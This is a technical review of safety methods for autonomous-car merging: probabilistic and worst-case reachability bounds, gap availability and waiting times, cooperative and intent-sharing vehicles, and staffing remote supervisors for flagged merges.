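Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how fast the car may approach the limit. If the condition inside the brackets always held, h could never become negative. Lyu and colleagues assume the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a known mean and spread, so the constraint reduces to a limit on the autonomous car's acceleration, with a margin of about 2.33 standard deviations.

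A fixed α can leave the car with no permitted acceleration. In one simulated merge, this happened partway through, and the cars then came closer than the 8-metre minimum. Lyu and colleagues adjust α at every step so that the car has a permitted acceleration whenever some value of α allows one. With this change, the cars kept the minimum distance in all 400 simulated trials with random starting conditions.

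The 99 percent applies to each moment separately. If a merge involved 40 independent checks, all of them would hold only 67 percent of the time, though one failed check does not usually mean a collision. The larger problem is the driver behavior that the method assumes. It assumes that the autonomous car knows the human-driven car's speed, and that the human driver varies randomly around that speed without deliberately accelerating or braking. A rear driver who decides to close the gap does not fit this assumption, and none of the 400 trials included one.

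Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, replace the single bell curve with a learned model that predicts several possible accelerations and their probabilities. The program uses these to calculate the probabilities of future positions, then adds up the probabilities of those where the two cars overlap. The method identified collisions effectively in simulated cut-in crashes. It gives a risk estimate rather than a guarantee, and the estimate is only as good as the learned model.

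### The case for worst-case bounds

Drivers who exceed a narrowed bound matter more for a fleet than for one car. Suppose the bound holds for 99.9 percent of drivers, and an autonomous car merges ten times a day between a lead driver and a rear driver. It meets a driver who exceeds the bound about once every 50 days. A fleet of 10,000 cars meets 200 a day. Most of these encounters will end harmlessly, because the driver has to exceed the bound at the moment when the autonomous car is relying on it. But the safety proof covers none of them, and recordings and models of sensible behaviour are worst at representing drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone.

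A second problem is that drivers may adapt to autonomous cars. If they notice that these cars always brake when someone pushes in, more of them may push in, and rear drivers may stop making room. A bound taken from earlier recordings would then no longer describe how people drive. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its proof assumes that new drives come from the same population as the calibration drives. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that a weighted version can correct for such a change if the designers know how much more or less likely each case has become. Nobody would know that in advance for drivers who are still adapting. None of the experiments above includes drivers who change their habits over repeated encounters, so the size of the effect is unknown.

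Worst-case bounds still hold when human drivers learn to exploit a cautious autonomous car, because the drivers can't brake harder than their tyres allow. The autonomous car loses time but keeps its safety guarantee. With a narrowed bound, the same learning makes the car less safe, possibly before anyone has collected enough data to notice.

The worst-case set also flagged all 15 safe roundabout encounters as unsafe, and a car that cautious would rarely get onto a busy motorway. The planner can instead use a narrow bound to choose a gap and start moving towards it, while the safety check uses the wide bound to confirm that the car can still turn back. This keeps the full guarantee until the car commits to the merge. The car can commit only if the gap passes the wide check or its designers have decided to accept a probability of safety instead of a guarantee.

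## How often the cautious car can proceed

A car that merges only into gaps that pass the worst-case check may wait a long time. The wait depends on how large a gap the check requires and how often traffic leaves gaps that large.

### Measures of lost progress

Researchers measure the cost of caution in several ways:

- Share of merges refused: how often the car reaches the end of its lane without finding a gap that passes the check.
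- Smallest gap accepted: the shortest time between two cars in the target lane that the car will merge into.
- Waiting time: how long the car takes to merge, compared with a human driver in the same traffic.
- Unneeded interventions: how often the safety filter overrides the planner when nothing would have gone wrong. Researchers can count these only in hindsight, as in the test on 15 roundabout encounters that had all ended safely.
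- Hard braking: how often and how sharply the car brakes or swerves, which the efficiency scores in the lane-swapping study captured.
- Effect on the cars behind: how much the merge makes the rear driver brake, and how far the delay spreads back.

The number of cars that get through does not show how rough the ride is. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) compared safety filters in simulated traffic at a roundabout and a junction. Two of them prevented every collision and let through almost the same number of cars, 1.18 and 1.20 a second. The first replaced any unsafe command with braking to a standstill, which happened 65.7 times per 1,000 decisions. The second changed commands as little as possible and fell back on full braking only 3.3 times per 1,000.

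### How many gaps are long enough

Suppose 1,200 cars an hour pass the merge point, one every three seconds on average. If they pass at random, a car is equally likely to come by at any instant, however long ago the last one passed. The share of gaps longer than T seconds is then

share = e^(−qT)

where q is the flow in cars per second, here one third. On average, 1/share − 1 gaps go by before one is long enough. A car standing at the merge point would wait (e^(qT) − 1)/q − T seconds for that gap to begin.

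| Gap needed | Share of gaps long enough | Gaps let by | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 37% | about 2 | 2 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 14% | about 6 | 13 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 7% | about 13 | 32 seconds |

Raising the requirement from six seconds to eight more than doubles the wait.

A merging car has fewer gaps to choose from than a stationary one because it moves along with the traffic. If it drives at 20 m/s beside traffic at 30 m/s, cars pass it at only a third of the rate at which they pass a fixed point. On an acceleration lane 250 metres long it has 12.5 seconds, in which one or two cars go by. By speeding up or slowing down it might reach three different gaps. It would have to refuse the merge if none of the three were long enough, and the chance of that is about 25 percent if it needs a gap of three seconds, 65 percent if it needs six and 81 percent if it needs eight.

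The gap needed depends on what the check assumes about the drivers. With the safe-distance formula and the limits used earlier, a merge at 25 m/s needs 22 metres to the lead car and 74 metres to the rear car. Adding the lengths of the autonomous car and the lead car, 5 metres each, gives 107 metres from front bumper to front bumper, or 4.3 seconds at that speed. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

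| Assumption about the rear driver | Gap needed | Share of gaps at 1,200 cars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Responds in 1 second, brakes at 4 m/s² or harder | 4.3 seconds | 24% |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 3.1 seconds | 35% |
| Responds in 2 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 15% |
| May accelerate throughout a 4-second lane change before responding | 6.8 seconds | 10% |

The last row shows the effect of a longer horizon.

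Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, use a simpler rule. They require a gap equal to the rear driver's response time plus the times the rear car and the merging car each need to brake to a stop. With a response time of one second, braking at 8 m/s², traffic at 25 m/s and a merging speed of 20 m/s, this comes to 6.6 seconds, and only 11 percent of gaps are that long. The rule is very cautious. Half the braking time would be enough even if the car in front stopped instantly, because a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed.

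### Where traffic is not random

Real cars don't pass at random. No driver follows at zero distance, so the shortest gaps are missing, and in heavy traffic most drivers settle at similar distances, so long gaps are rare too. Zhu and Tasic (2021), in *Safety analysis of freeway on-ramp merging with the presence of autonomous vehicles*, fitted a curve to gaps recorded beside an on-ramp on Interstate 80 in California. The mean was 2.94 seconds, close to that in the calculation above. In their curve, the share of gaps longer than T seconds is

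share = [1 + (T / 2.20)^4.53]^(−0.67)

| Gap needed | Random traffic with the same mean | Fitted curve | Gaps let by, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 36% | 34% | 2 |
| 6 seconds | 13% | 5% | 20 |
| 8 seconds | 7% | 2% | 49 |

The random model's error hardly matters for a car that can use a three-second gap, but for a car that needs six or eight seconds, the model makes usable gaps look about three times as common as they were. The exact figures depend on the fit, because any recording contains few very long gaps. The 21,045 readings came from about 15 minutes of slow traffic, with one reading every tenth of a second, so they probably represent only a few hundred cars. On a quieter road, the model can make usable gaps look rarer than they are, because cars bunch up behind a lorry and leave long gaps between bunches.

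Zhu and Tasic also estimated which gaps human drivers accept. In 193 merges, with the longest gaps left out, drivers entered gaps averaging about 4.6 seconds. A recording doesn't show the shortest gap a driver would have taken, so the researchers assumed it was 60 percent of the gap used, or 2.78 seconds on average. The drivers also used nearly the whole acceleration lane, typically merging with about 11 of its 100 metres left.

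No such recordings existed for autonomous cars, so Zhu and Tasic assumed that an aggressive car would accept gaps as short as 1.90 seconds, a normal one 2.95 and a conservative one 5.20. On their fitted curve, 76 percent of gaps are long enough for the aggressive car, 35 percent for the normal one and 7 percent for the conservative one. The conservative car would let 13 gaps go by on average before merging.

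### The freezing robot

In dense traffic there may be no gap that passes the check. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the same difficulty for robots that move through crowds, called the freezing robot problem. The planner predicts where each person might go, and the area each person might occupy grows the further ahead it predicts. With enough people, every path forward crosses a place where somebody might be, so the planner rejects them all as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a way through usually exists.

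Better prediction helps in a sparse crowd, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that it can't solve the problem. Even if the planner knew exactly where each person was about to walk, the robot would go all the way round a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder, although they would have moved apart to let it through. This happens because the planner wrongly assumes that people's paths don't depend on what the robot does.

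In a busy motorway lane where cars travel at 25 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, the front bumpers are 37.5 metres apart, but the merge above needs 107 metres. If every driver holds their speed, there is no usable gap, even for a car that predicts this perfectly. The rear driver might slow down for a car that is indicating, however. Worst-case reachable sets leave even less usable space, and a better predictor doesn't shrink them.

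One reply is to have the planner predict how people make room for each other. In a study reported in 2013, Trautman tested this in 488 runs with a robot in a university dining hall at lunchtime. At close to one person per square metre, a planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A similar planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. In one run, a robot that didn't expect people to make room swerved so far that it hit a wall.

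*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the idea to merging in simulation. The autonomous car accelerates to see how the drivers in the target lane react, then merges ahead of one who leaves more room. The simulated drivers followed the car in front by an average of either one or two seconds. When all of them followed at one second, the autonomous car kept slowing down until it finally got in. Relying on cooperation therefore helps only if some driver leaves room. The planner must also predict which drivers will do so, and a wrong prediction is much more dangerous at 25 m/s than at walking pace.

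The other reply is that a car can start moving before it knows what the other drivers will do, as long as it keeps a safe way out. In *Multi-World Motion Planning*, Davis, Sohre and Guy have a robot plan separately for each likely outcome and stay on a path that is safe in all of them until it can tell which is happening. This partly solves the freezing problem, because the robot's path has to be safe in every predicted future only for the next moment or two.

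*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) extends the method to several drivers whose intentions become clear at different times. In a simulated motorway overtaking manoeuvre, four other drivers each had two possible intentions, making 16 combinations. A plan that could split into alternatives only once didn't finish the manoeuvre in the time allowed, while a plan that could split four times overtook the slower cars safely. Even with a limit on computation for both plans, the successful one took a median of 2.14 seconds to compute at each step, too slow for a car that replans several times a second. Splitting more often didn't give a better result in every simulated encounter.

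Yang and colleagues' planner combines an escape plan with learned reachable sets. In dense simulated traffic, it averaged speeds 14 to 20 percent higher than the methods they compared it with. On a ramp, however, an escape plan helps only until the car commits to merging.

### Safe distances in recorded traffic

Critics also object that a car keeping a provably safe distance leaves a gap that invites others to cut in, after which it has to drop back and open another. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested this on recordings from June 2005 of 6,101 vehicles on a Los Angeles motorway and 2,442 on a boulevard. They left every car's movements as recorded and changed only its reaction time, from 2 seconds for a human driver to 0.3 seconds for a machine. They assumed that all cars brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², so at equal speeds the safe distance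 is speed multiplied by reaction time. At 25 m/s, that is 50 metres for the human and 7.5 metres for the machine.

The table shows how often the car behind was closer than its safe distance. It leaves out cars more than five times that distance away.

| Moment | Boulevard, human | Boulevard, machine | Motorway, human | Motorway, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following in lane | 52% | 3% | 61% | 1% |
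| Just before another car moves in | 24% | 1% | 29% | 0% |
| Just after another car moves in | 48% | 11% | 79% | 14% |

More than half the human drivers followed too closely for their own reaction times, while a machine at the same distances would nearly always have been safe. A machine could therefore keep a provably safe distance from the car ahead without leaving an unusually large gap. The second row also weakens the claim that large gaps cause cut-ins, since more than a quarter of the motorway cut-ins went into gaps that were already too short for the driver behind. Machine reaction times of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds gave similar results.

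This answers the objection for a car that follows others, but a merging car also has a human driver behind it. After 79 percent of the motorway lane changes, that driver was too close by the two-second standard, so an autonomous car that insisted on meeting the standard would have had to refuse those lane changes. The recordings include lane changes of all kinds, so the share for ramp merges may differ.

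Drivers may also treat autonomous cars differently, which recordings from 2005 can't show. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's autonomous cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of a human-driven one. The difference remained among cars at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). Of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, 68 percent left less than 10 metres, against 52 percent of the others. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of Waymo cars, at 9 percent against 14 percent.

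In the two seconds after the cut-in, the Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h and the human-driven cars by 1.4 km/h. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may simply trust it to brake reliably. The recordings can't show which explanation is right, or whether the drivers had noticed what kind of car it was. The distances may also be unreliable, because the median of the smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.1 metres for the Waymo cars, which is larger than the median at the moment of entry. That is impossible if both figures measure the same thing.

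A short gap can be safe if the car ahead is moving faster. The median car that cut in ahead of a Waymo car was travelling at 51.7 km/h, 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo. At those speeds, Althoff and Lösch's formula requires a gap of only about half a metre if the automated car reacts in 0.3 seconds. A filter that braked whenever another car moved in less than 10 metres ahead would intervene in two thirds of these cut-ins, often unnecessarily. Alhuraish and colleagues nevertheless recommend at least 2 metres of extra room beside other lanes, because planners tuned on human-driven cars may treat a 7.6-metre gap as normal.

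### The cost to everyone else

Safe distances also limit how many cars a road can carry. *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang and Wei, 2018) derives this limit for a straight road without merges, where every car is automated and keeps a provably safe distance. The paper uses a speed of 100 km/h, a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 9 m/s². If cars are also 5 metres long and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the spacing from the front of one car to the front of the next is 24 metres. A lane could then carry about 4,170 cars an hour, roughly twice what a busy motorway lane carries today. If each car has to allow for a 5 percent error in the speed of the car ahead, the spacing grows to 28 metres and the capacity falls by 15 percent.

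If every driver at 25 m/s kept the 74 metres that the earlier formula requires of a rear car, a lane would carry about 1,130 cars an hour, fewer than in the random-traffic example. A merging car that requires this distance needs more room than the drivers around it leave for one another.

*Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) reports that, in simulations of mixed traffic, an earlier controller that assumed worst-case braking by the car ahead significantly reduced road capacity unless most cars were connected and automated. The researchers then replaced the worst-case assumption with a limit on the probability of getting too close. This is a weaker safety guarantee, but capacity improved once enough cars were connected and automated.

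The merging car's speed matters too. A car that enters the lane slowly and then speeds up leaves an empty stretch of road in front of it that nobody behind can use. Tang and Hu derive the lane's remaining capacity as

capacity × (1 − r (v − v_A)² / (2 a v))

where r is the number of merging cars per second, v the speed of the traffic, v_A the speed at which cars merge and a their acceleration. The fraction (v − v_A)²/(2a) is how far the merging car falls behind a car already at full speed, and dividing by v turns that distance into time. The table uses traffic at 25 m/s, acceleration of 3 m/s² and 300 merging cars an hour.

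| Merging speed | Road lost per merge | Time lost per merge | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 4 m | 0.2 seconds | 1% |
| 10 m/s | 38 m | 1.5 seconds | 13% |
| From a standstill | 104 m | 4.2 seconds | 35% |

A car that stops at the end of the acceleration lane because no gap passed its check therefore delays many others when it enters. The formula applies to a full lane where drivers can't overtake the merging car, so the loss is smaller in lighter traffic.

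Tang and Hu describe a trade-off between merging early at low speed and late at high speed. Under their rule, a car merging at 10 m/s needs a shorter gap than one merging at 25 m/s (5.4 seconds against 7.3), but it disturbs the traffic more. The slower car needs a shorter gap because the rule ignores how fast the rear car closes in. The safe-distance formula includes the closing speed and gives 4.7 seconds for the slow merge and 4.3 for the fast one, so merging slowly has no advantage under that formula.

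### A roundabout where certified cars were bolder than people

A provably safe car isn't always more cautious than a human driver. Xu and colleagues also took drone recordings of 1,264 cars and vans at a roundabout in Aachen, Germany, and replaced each vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the recorded time, place and speed and followed the same route. A learned planner drove each simulated vehicle, and a safety filter allowed an action only if all the vehicles could still brake to a standstill along their routes without touching.

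| | Human drivers | Certified planners |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Time to arrival at which entering first became more likely than waiting | 3.89 seconds | 1.39 seconds |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

The time to arrival is how long the next car already in the roundabout would take to reach the merge point. People usually gave way unless this time was more than 3.89 seconds, while the certified cars usually went first if it was more than 1.39 seconds. There were no collisions over 115 kilometres of driving. About 90 percent of the time saved came before the merge point. The ride was much jerkier because neither the planner's training nor the filter penalised jerk.

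The difference comes from the other cars. Xu and colleagues replaced every human driver, so each car in the roundabout ran the same filter and received the positions, speeds and routes of the others without delay. The filter also had no right-of-way rule. In one scenario, a car entered close in front of another, and the car behind braked from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let it in. In the original recording, the human driver of the entering car had waited 5.4 seconds for that car and two others.

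The filter guarantees that nobody collides as long as everyone brakes when it requires them to, but cars may still have to brake. Whether a gap is provably safe or dangerous can therefore depend on who is driving the car already in the roundabout. Suppose that car is travelling at 8.8 m/s and is 1.39 seconds, or about 12 metres, from the merge point. If the filter makes it brake at 6 m/s² after a tenth of a second, it stops in 7.3 metres, so it misses the entering car even if that car stops at the merge point. A human driver who takes a full second to react has only 3.4 metres left to brake in and would hit the stopped car at about 6 m/s.

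People also wait because they don't know the other driver's route and because the cars already in the roundabout have the right of way. An autonomous car that made those cars brake this hard would violate the rules that legal safety requires it to follow. Xu and colleagues leave traffic that includes human drivers to future work, so the 1.39 seconds is what cars can achieve when all of them cooperate.

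For a human-driven car in the roundabout, the check would have to use human limits. If the driver may speed up at 1.5 m/s² for one second before braking at 4 m/s², the human-driven car needs 23 metres to stop, and the entering car could go first only if the other was at least 2.6 seconds away. That gap is still shorter than the 3.89 seconds at which people chose to go, because the check also relies on the other driver to brake.

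## Remote supervisors and connected cars for merges that fail the check

Hickert and colleagues propose that when their arrival test flags a merge, a remote supervisor take over the driving until the merge is complete. Flagged merges then take up supervisor time instead of making the car wait, so even a test that flags many harmless merges may be practical.

Hickert and colleagues aim for human-level safety, meaning that of a capable, attentive driver. They do not promise crash-free driving, because remote drivers can also make mistakes. They calculate how many supervisors a fleet needs so that one is free almost every time the test flags a merge.

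### How many supervisors a fleet needs

The calculation starts with the chance that the test flags a merge. Hickert and colleagues model the motorway as a single-lane loop of length c with R cars on it, each equally likely to be anywhere. Car i can cover at most d_i metres within the horizon, so it can reach the merge point only if it is in the last d_i metres before it. The chance of that is d_i/c. The chance that at least one car can reach the merge point is at most the sum of the separate chances:

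P(flag) ≤ (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_R) / c

In the earlier example, a car at 30 m/s could cover 169 metres in five seconds. At a flow of 250 cars an hour, such cars are 432 metres apart on average, so the bound is 39 percent. At 1,000 cars an hour the bound exceeds 100 percent, because the sum includes overlapping stretches of road more than once. If the cars are placed independently, the true figure is about 79 percent.

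The bound also applies only to a single moment. A merging car needs several seconds to cover the last stretch of the ramp, and in five seconds another 150 metres of traffic comes within range. The test will therefore flag more merges than the bound suggests.

A flagged merge can't wait in a queue. If all k supervisors are busy, it goes unsupervised. Suppose λ flagged merges arrive per second, at random, and each takes a supervisor 1/μ seconds on average. The load A = λ/μ is the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough of them. When q supervisors are busy, calls end at a rate of qμ. In the long run, the number of busy supervisors rises from q − 1 to q as often as it falls back, so

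λ p(q − 1) = qμ p(q)

where p(q) is the share of time with exactly q busy. Each p(q) is therefore A/q times the one before it. Since the shares add up to one, the chance that a new call finds everyone busy is

P_k = (A^k / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k/k!)

Suppose autonomous cars make 1,000 merges an hour, the test flags 40 percent of them, and each flagged merge takes a remote supervisor 30 seconds. That is 12,000 seconds of work an hour, which would keep an average of 3.33 supervisors busy at any moment.

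| Supervisors | Flagged merges left uncovered | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24% | 97 an hour |
| 6 | 7.2% | 29 an hour |
| 10 | 0.17% | one every 90 minutes |
| 12 | 0.014% | one every 18 hours |
| 15 | 0.0002% | one every 55 days |

The last few supervisors improve reliability the most, although they are idle most of the time. Errors in estimating the load matter just as much. If a merge takes 60 seconds instead of 30, ten supervisors leave 6.6 percent uncovered. If the motorway carries 1,200 cars an hour, the test flags about 85 percent of merges and ten supervisors leave about 8 percent uncovered. The 40 percent in the example therefore corresponds to light traffic.

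The loss formula depends only on the average length of a call, so the result is not affected by the fact that Hickert and colleagues' model allows calls that take almost no time, which they worry is unrealistic.

### Cars that announce what they will do

An autonomous car on the motorway can send its plan for the next few seconds to the merging car by radio. The motorway car's reachable set then shrinks from everywhere it might be to where it will be. Hickert and colleagues take the length of this smaller set to be the length of the car plus any safety margin. In the bound above, a car that shares its plan adds about 5 metres to the sum instead of 169.

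A human driver might brake in front of a connected car and force it to change its plan. Hickert and colleagues argue that this rarely matters. If the driver brakes far from the merge point, the connected car is too far away to endanger the merge. If the driver brakes just before the merge point, the human-driven car has already triggered a call. If the driver brakes just after it, the human-driven car got past without a call only because the merging car was still too far away, so the connected car has the whole horizon to adjust.

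Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) compare two kinds of message in *Conflict Analysis for Cooperative Maneuvering With Status and Intent Sharing via V2X Communication*, the source of the conflict charts. In status sharing, a car broadcasts its present position and speed. Intent sharing adds the range of speeds and accelerations the car intends to use, as in the earlier five-car simulation. For example, a car under cruise control might broadcast that it intends to stay between 27 and 29 m/s and to accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s² for the next 15 seconds.

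One status message is enough for a conflict-free merge if it arrives early enough. Let s be the length of the conflict zone plus one car, let a, b and v be the merging car's limits on acceleration, braking and speed, and let v_H be the other car's top speed. On an ordinary ramp, the other car must still be at least this far from the zone:

r = v_H × max( √(2s/a), (s + v²/(2b)) / v )

The first time in the brackets is how long a merging car needs to clear the zone from a standstill at its edge. The second is how long it needs at top speed from the last point where it could still have stopped. From further away than r, the merging car can always either get through first or stop and wait, provided the other car keeps to its minimum speed. With the limits Wang and colleagues chose, r is 124 metres, which is within the range of current radios but often beyond what cameras can detect.

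Intent sharing helps when the message comes later than that. In the earlier example with a 15-metre zone, merging ahead from 70 metres was uncertain because the conflict-free region ended at 63 metres. If the other car announces that it will stay between 29 and 30 m/s, its earliest possible arrival changes from 3.7 to 4 seconds. The conflict-free region then extends to 72 metres, so the merge from 70 metres is conflict-free. Wang and colleagues prove that an announcement can only enlarge the conflict-free and conflict regions, and that the uncertain region disappears if the announced motion is exact.

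They compared the charts with real driving at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. One car drove along the main road under cruise control at 13.4 m/s. A second car started from a standstill at various places and times, and its driver judged whether to merge ahead or behind. No driver merged ahead from the conflict region, and most successful merges ahead began in the conflict-free region. Most failures, in which both cars were in the zone at once, began in the uncertain or conflict regions. In one of these, the driver pulled out, realised the mistake after about 3.5 seconds, and slowed to merge behind. A simulated autonomous car with the same start immediately chose to merge behind and avoided a conflict.

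Because people drove both cars, the drives support the charts but not the automated controller. The speeds were also about half those of a motorway. Wang and colleagues tested higher speeds by simulating a merge in front of a car recorded on the US-23 motorway in Michigan. The recorded car was 202 metres from the zone at 22.6 m/s, and the simulated car was 210 metres away at 25 m/s. With status messages alone, the simulated car could guarantee only a merge behind the other car. When it also received a message that the other car would stay between 21 and 27 m/s and accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s², it could merge ahead and finished sooner. More frequent status messages also saved time, but less. The simulation covers a single encounter, and the announced range again came from the recording itself.

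Later work on sharing intentions between vehicles fills some of the practical gaps. In *Experimental Validation of Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering* (2023), Wang, Avedisov and colleagues sent intentions over commercially available radios to warn a human driver during a motorway merge, which improved both safety and time efficiency. Their *Multi-Vehicle Conflict Management With Status and Intent Sharing Under Time Delays* (2023) extended the analysis to several vehicles and to delays. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026), Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues found substantially more successful coordinated lane changes on a motorway when cars shared their plans than when they predicted one another's movements from current motion.

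None of this shrinks the reachable set of a car whose driver controls the pedals, because a person can't broadcast a reliable range of future accelerations. A car without a radio also stays invisible behind a noise barrier. The benefit therefore depends on how many nearby cars are automated and connected.

### Cars that hold back the traffic behind them

Besides announcing its plan, a cooperating car can slow down to leave a gap. On a single-lane road, this shields the merging car from all the drivers behind the cooperating car, because they can't pass it. A human-driven car can then trigger a call to a remote supervisor only if it is within reach of the merge point and no cooperating car is between it and that point.

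Take the loop's length as 1, and suppose S cooperating cars and the human-driven cars are spread evenly and independently. For a human-driven car at distance h from the merge point, the chance that all S cooperating cars are further away is (1 − h)^S. Adding this up over every distance within the car's reach d gives

∫₀^d (1 − h)^S dh = (1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) / (S + 1)

Without cooperation, the chance is d. With d = 0.1, five cooperating cars lower it to 0.078, and the same reduction applies to every human-driven car in the sum. If the reach d is only 0.01 of the loop, five cars lower the chance by 2.5 percent, because there is rarely a human-driven car to hold back.

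Real traffic bunches up behind a slow car, which increases the benefit. When Hickert and colleagues assume that human drivers tend to follow close behind the cooperating cars, the chance falls to 0.052 with five cooperating cars out of 16.

Their main result uses this bunched pattern. With 30 percent of cars autonomous and cooperating, a team of supervisors covers 99.9999 percent of flagged merges, compared with just over 90 percent without cooperation. The calculation assumes free-flowing traffic, ramps that feed in a total of 10,000 cars an hour, and a reach of a tenth of the road between ramps, which fits motorways in Washington and California. A merge takes a supervisor between 15 and 60 seconds on average.

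A modest drop in calls can have a large effect because, under the loss formula, the uncovered share falls steeply as calls decrease. In the earlier example with ten supervisors, halving the calls cuts the uncovered share almost 200-fold, from 0.17 percent to 0.0009 percent. Coverage is worst when human-driven and autonomous cars are about equally common. Once autonomous cars are more common than that, adding more of them prevents more calls than it creates.

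The 99.9999 percent is the share of flagged merges for which a supervisor is free, not the share that end safely. Hickert and colleagues point out that a flagged merge without a free supervisor need not end in a crash, since the test is so cautious. A supervised merge can also still go wrong. If remote drivers mishandled one merge in 100,000, raising coverage from 99.999 to 99.9999 percent would make little difference.

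The blocking is the most doubtful step. Hickert and colleagues allow the cooperating car to stop if necessary, and assume that it slows gently enough for the drivers behind to respond safely. To open 50 metres of extra space, a car has to drive 5 m/s slower than the car ahead for ten seconds, so on a motorway it must start about 250 metres before the merge point. The rear-end risk then passes to drivers who are not part of the scheme. On a road with several lanes, those drivers can also overtake and cut into the new gap.

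### A simulated day in southern California

The loop model uses no real traffic data. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) therefore used road-sensor counts from 1 August 2018 to reconstruct a day of traffic on the motorways of three Californian counties, with 1,097 merge points. They replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the simulated cars with autonomous ones and applied the arrival test with a five-second horizon. The table shows the most supervisors needed at any moment in Los Angeles County.

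| Autonomous share | Every car, all the time | Every merge | Flagged merges | Flagged merges, plans shared | Flagged merges, cars also make room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,067 | 38 | 32 | 29 | 25 |
| 50% | 10,181 | 60 | 48 | 41 | 36 |
| 75% | 15,329 | 82 | 67 | 49 | 38 |

Nearly all the reduction in supervisors comes from supervising only merges. The arrival test adds little in Los Angeles, where a car is usually within reach of the merge point. But in San Bernardino County, where traffic is sparser, it cuts the peak from 46 supervisors to 22 when a quarter of cars are autonomous.

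The cooperating cars in this simulation move into the next lane when there is space, instead of slowing down. Cooperation lowered average speed by at most 3.1 percent. It reduced the peak number of supervisors in most cases, but when half the cars were autonomous, San Bernardino County needed 33 supervisors with cooperation and 27 with plan sharing alone.

Hickert and colleagues also compared cooperating cars with unconnected ones at the busiest hour, with the same number of supervisors. They measured the improvement in "nines", where each extra nine means ten times fewer uncovered merges. The gain was one nine at a 25 percent share, four at 50 percent and six at 75 percent, an average of 3.67. The loop model's headline result is a gain of about five nines at a 30 percent share, so the simulated traffic supports a much smaller benefit in the early years, when the fleet would need it most.

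Combining the counties' teams also saves staff, because the counties rarely peak at the same time. By the loss formula, three separate teams of ten, each with a load of 3.33, would leave 0.17 percent of flagged merges uncovered. A single team of 21 serving all three counties would leave 0.09 percent.

### Taking over in five seconds

A supervisor who answers immediately still has to understand the scene and take control. Hickert and colleagues justify their five-second horizon by citing a review of 129 studies in which more than 80 percent of 520 average takeover times were below five seconds. They also cite a press report that Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, answered 98 percent of its cars' remote calls within three seconds.

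Neither figure comes close to the reliability they calculate. With an average below five seconds, many individual takeovers could still take longer, and the people in those studies were sitting in the car. The Cruise figure measures only how soon someone answered, and two calls in 100 took longer than three seconds. If even one takeover in 100 comes too late, most of the gain from raising coverage from 99 to 99.9999 percent is lost.

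A five-second horizon also leaves little distance for stopping. An autonomous car travelling at 20 m/s that can accelerate at 1.5 m/s² could reach the merge point within five seconds from 119 metres away. If the car holds its speed while the supervisor takes five seconds to gain control, 19 metres remain, but the car needs 25 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². Hickert and colleagues reply that cars rarely accelerate as hard as they can, so the real margin is longer than the horizon. In this example, it is 0.9 seconds longer. An eight-second horizon would leave 108 metres, enough for gentle braking, but would flag more merges.

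A stored fail-safe trajectory would make the scheme less fragile. If nobody takes control in time, a car with a verified stop on the ramp can brake and miss the merge without endangering anyone. With this fallback, the supervisor must take over before the car reaches its last safe stopping point.

### What remote staff do in practice

Robotaxi and driverless lorry companies already employ remote staff, but in a different role. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how they use these workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only give advice, and that if a lorry's call goes unanswered, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's staff mostly help cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, but only at up to 10 mph (4.5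 m/s), which is far too slow for a motorway merge.

Waymo, the largest operator, does not use remote drivers. When a situation is ambiguous, its cars send staff a request for information and keep driving while they wait. Waymo says these requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", and that the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. One tool lets staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training by February 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

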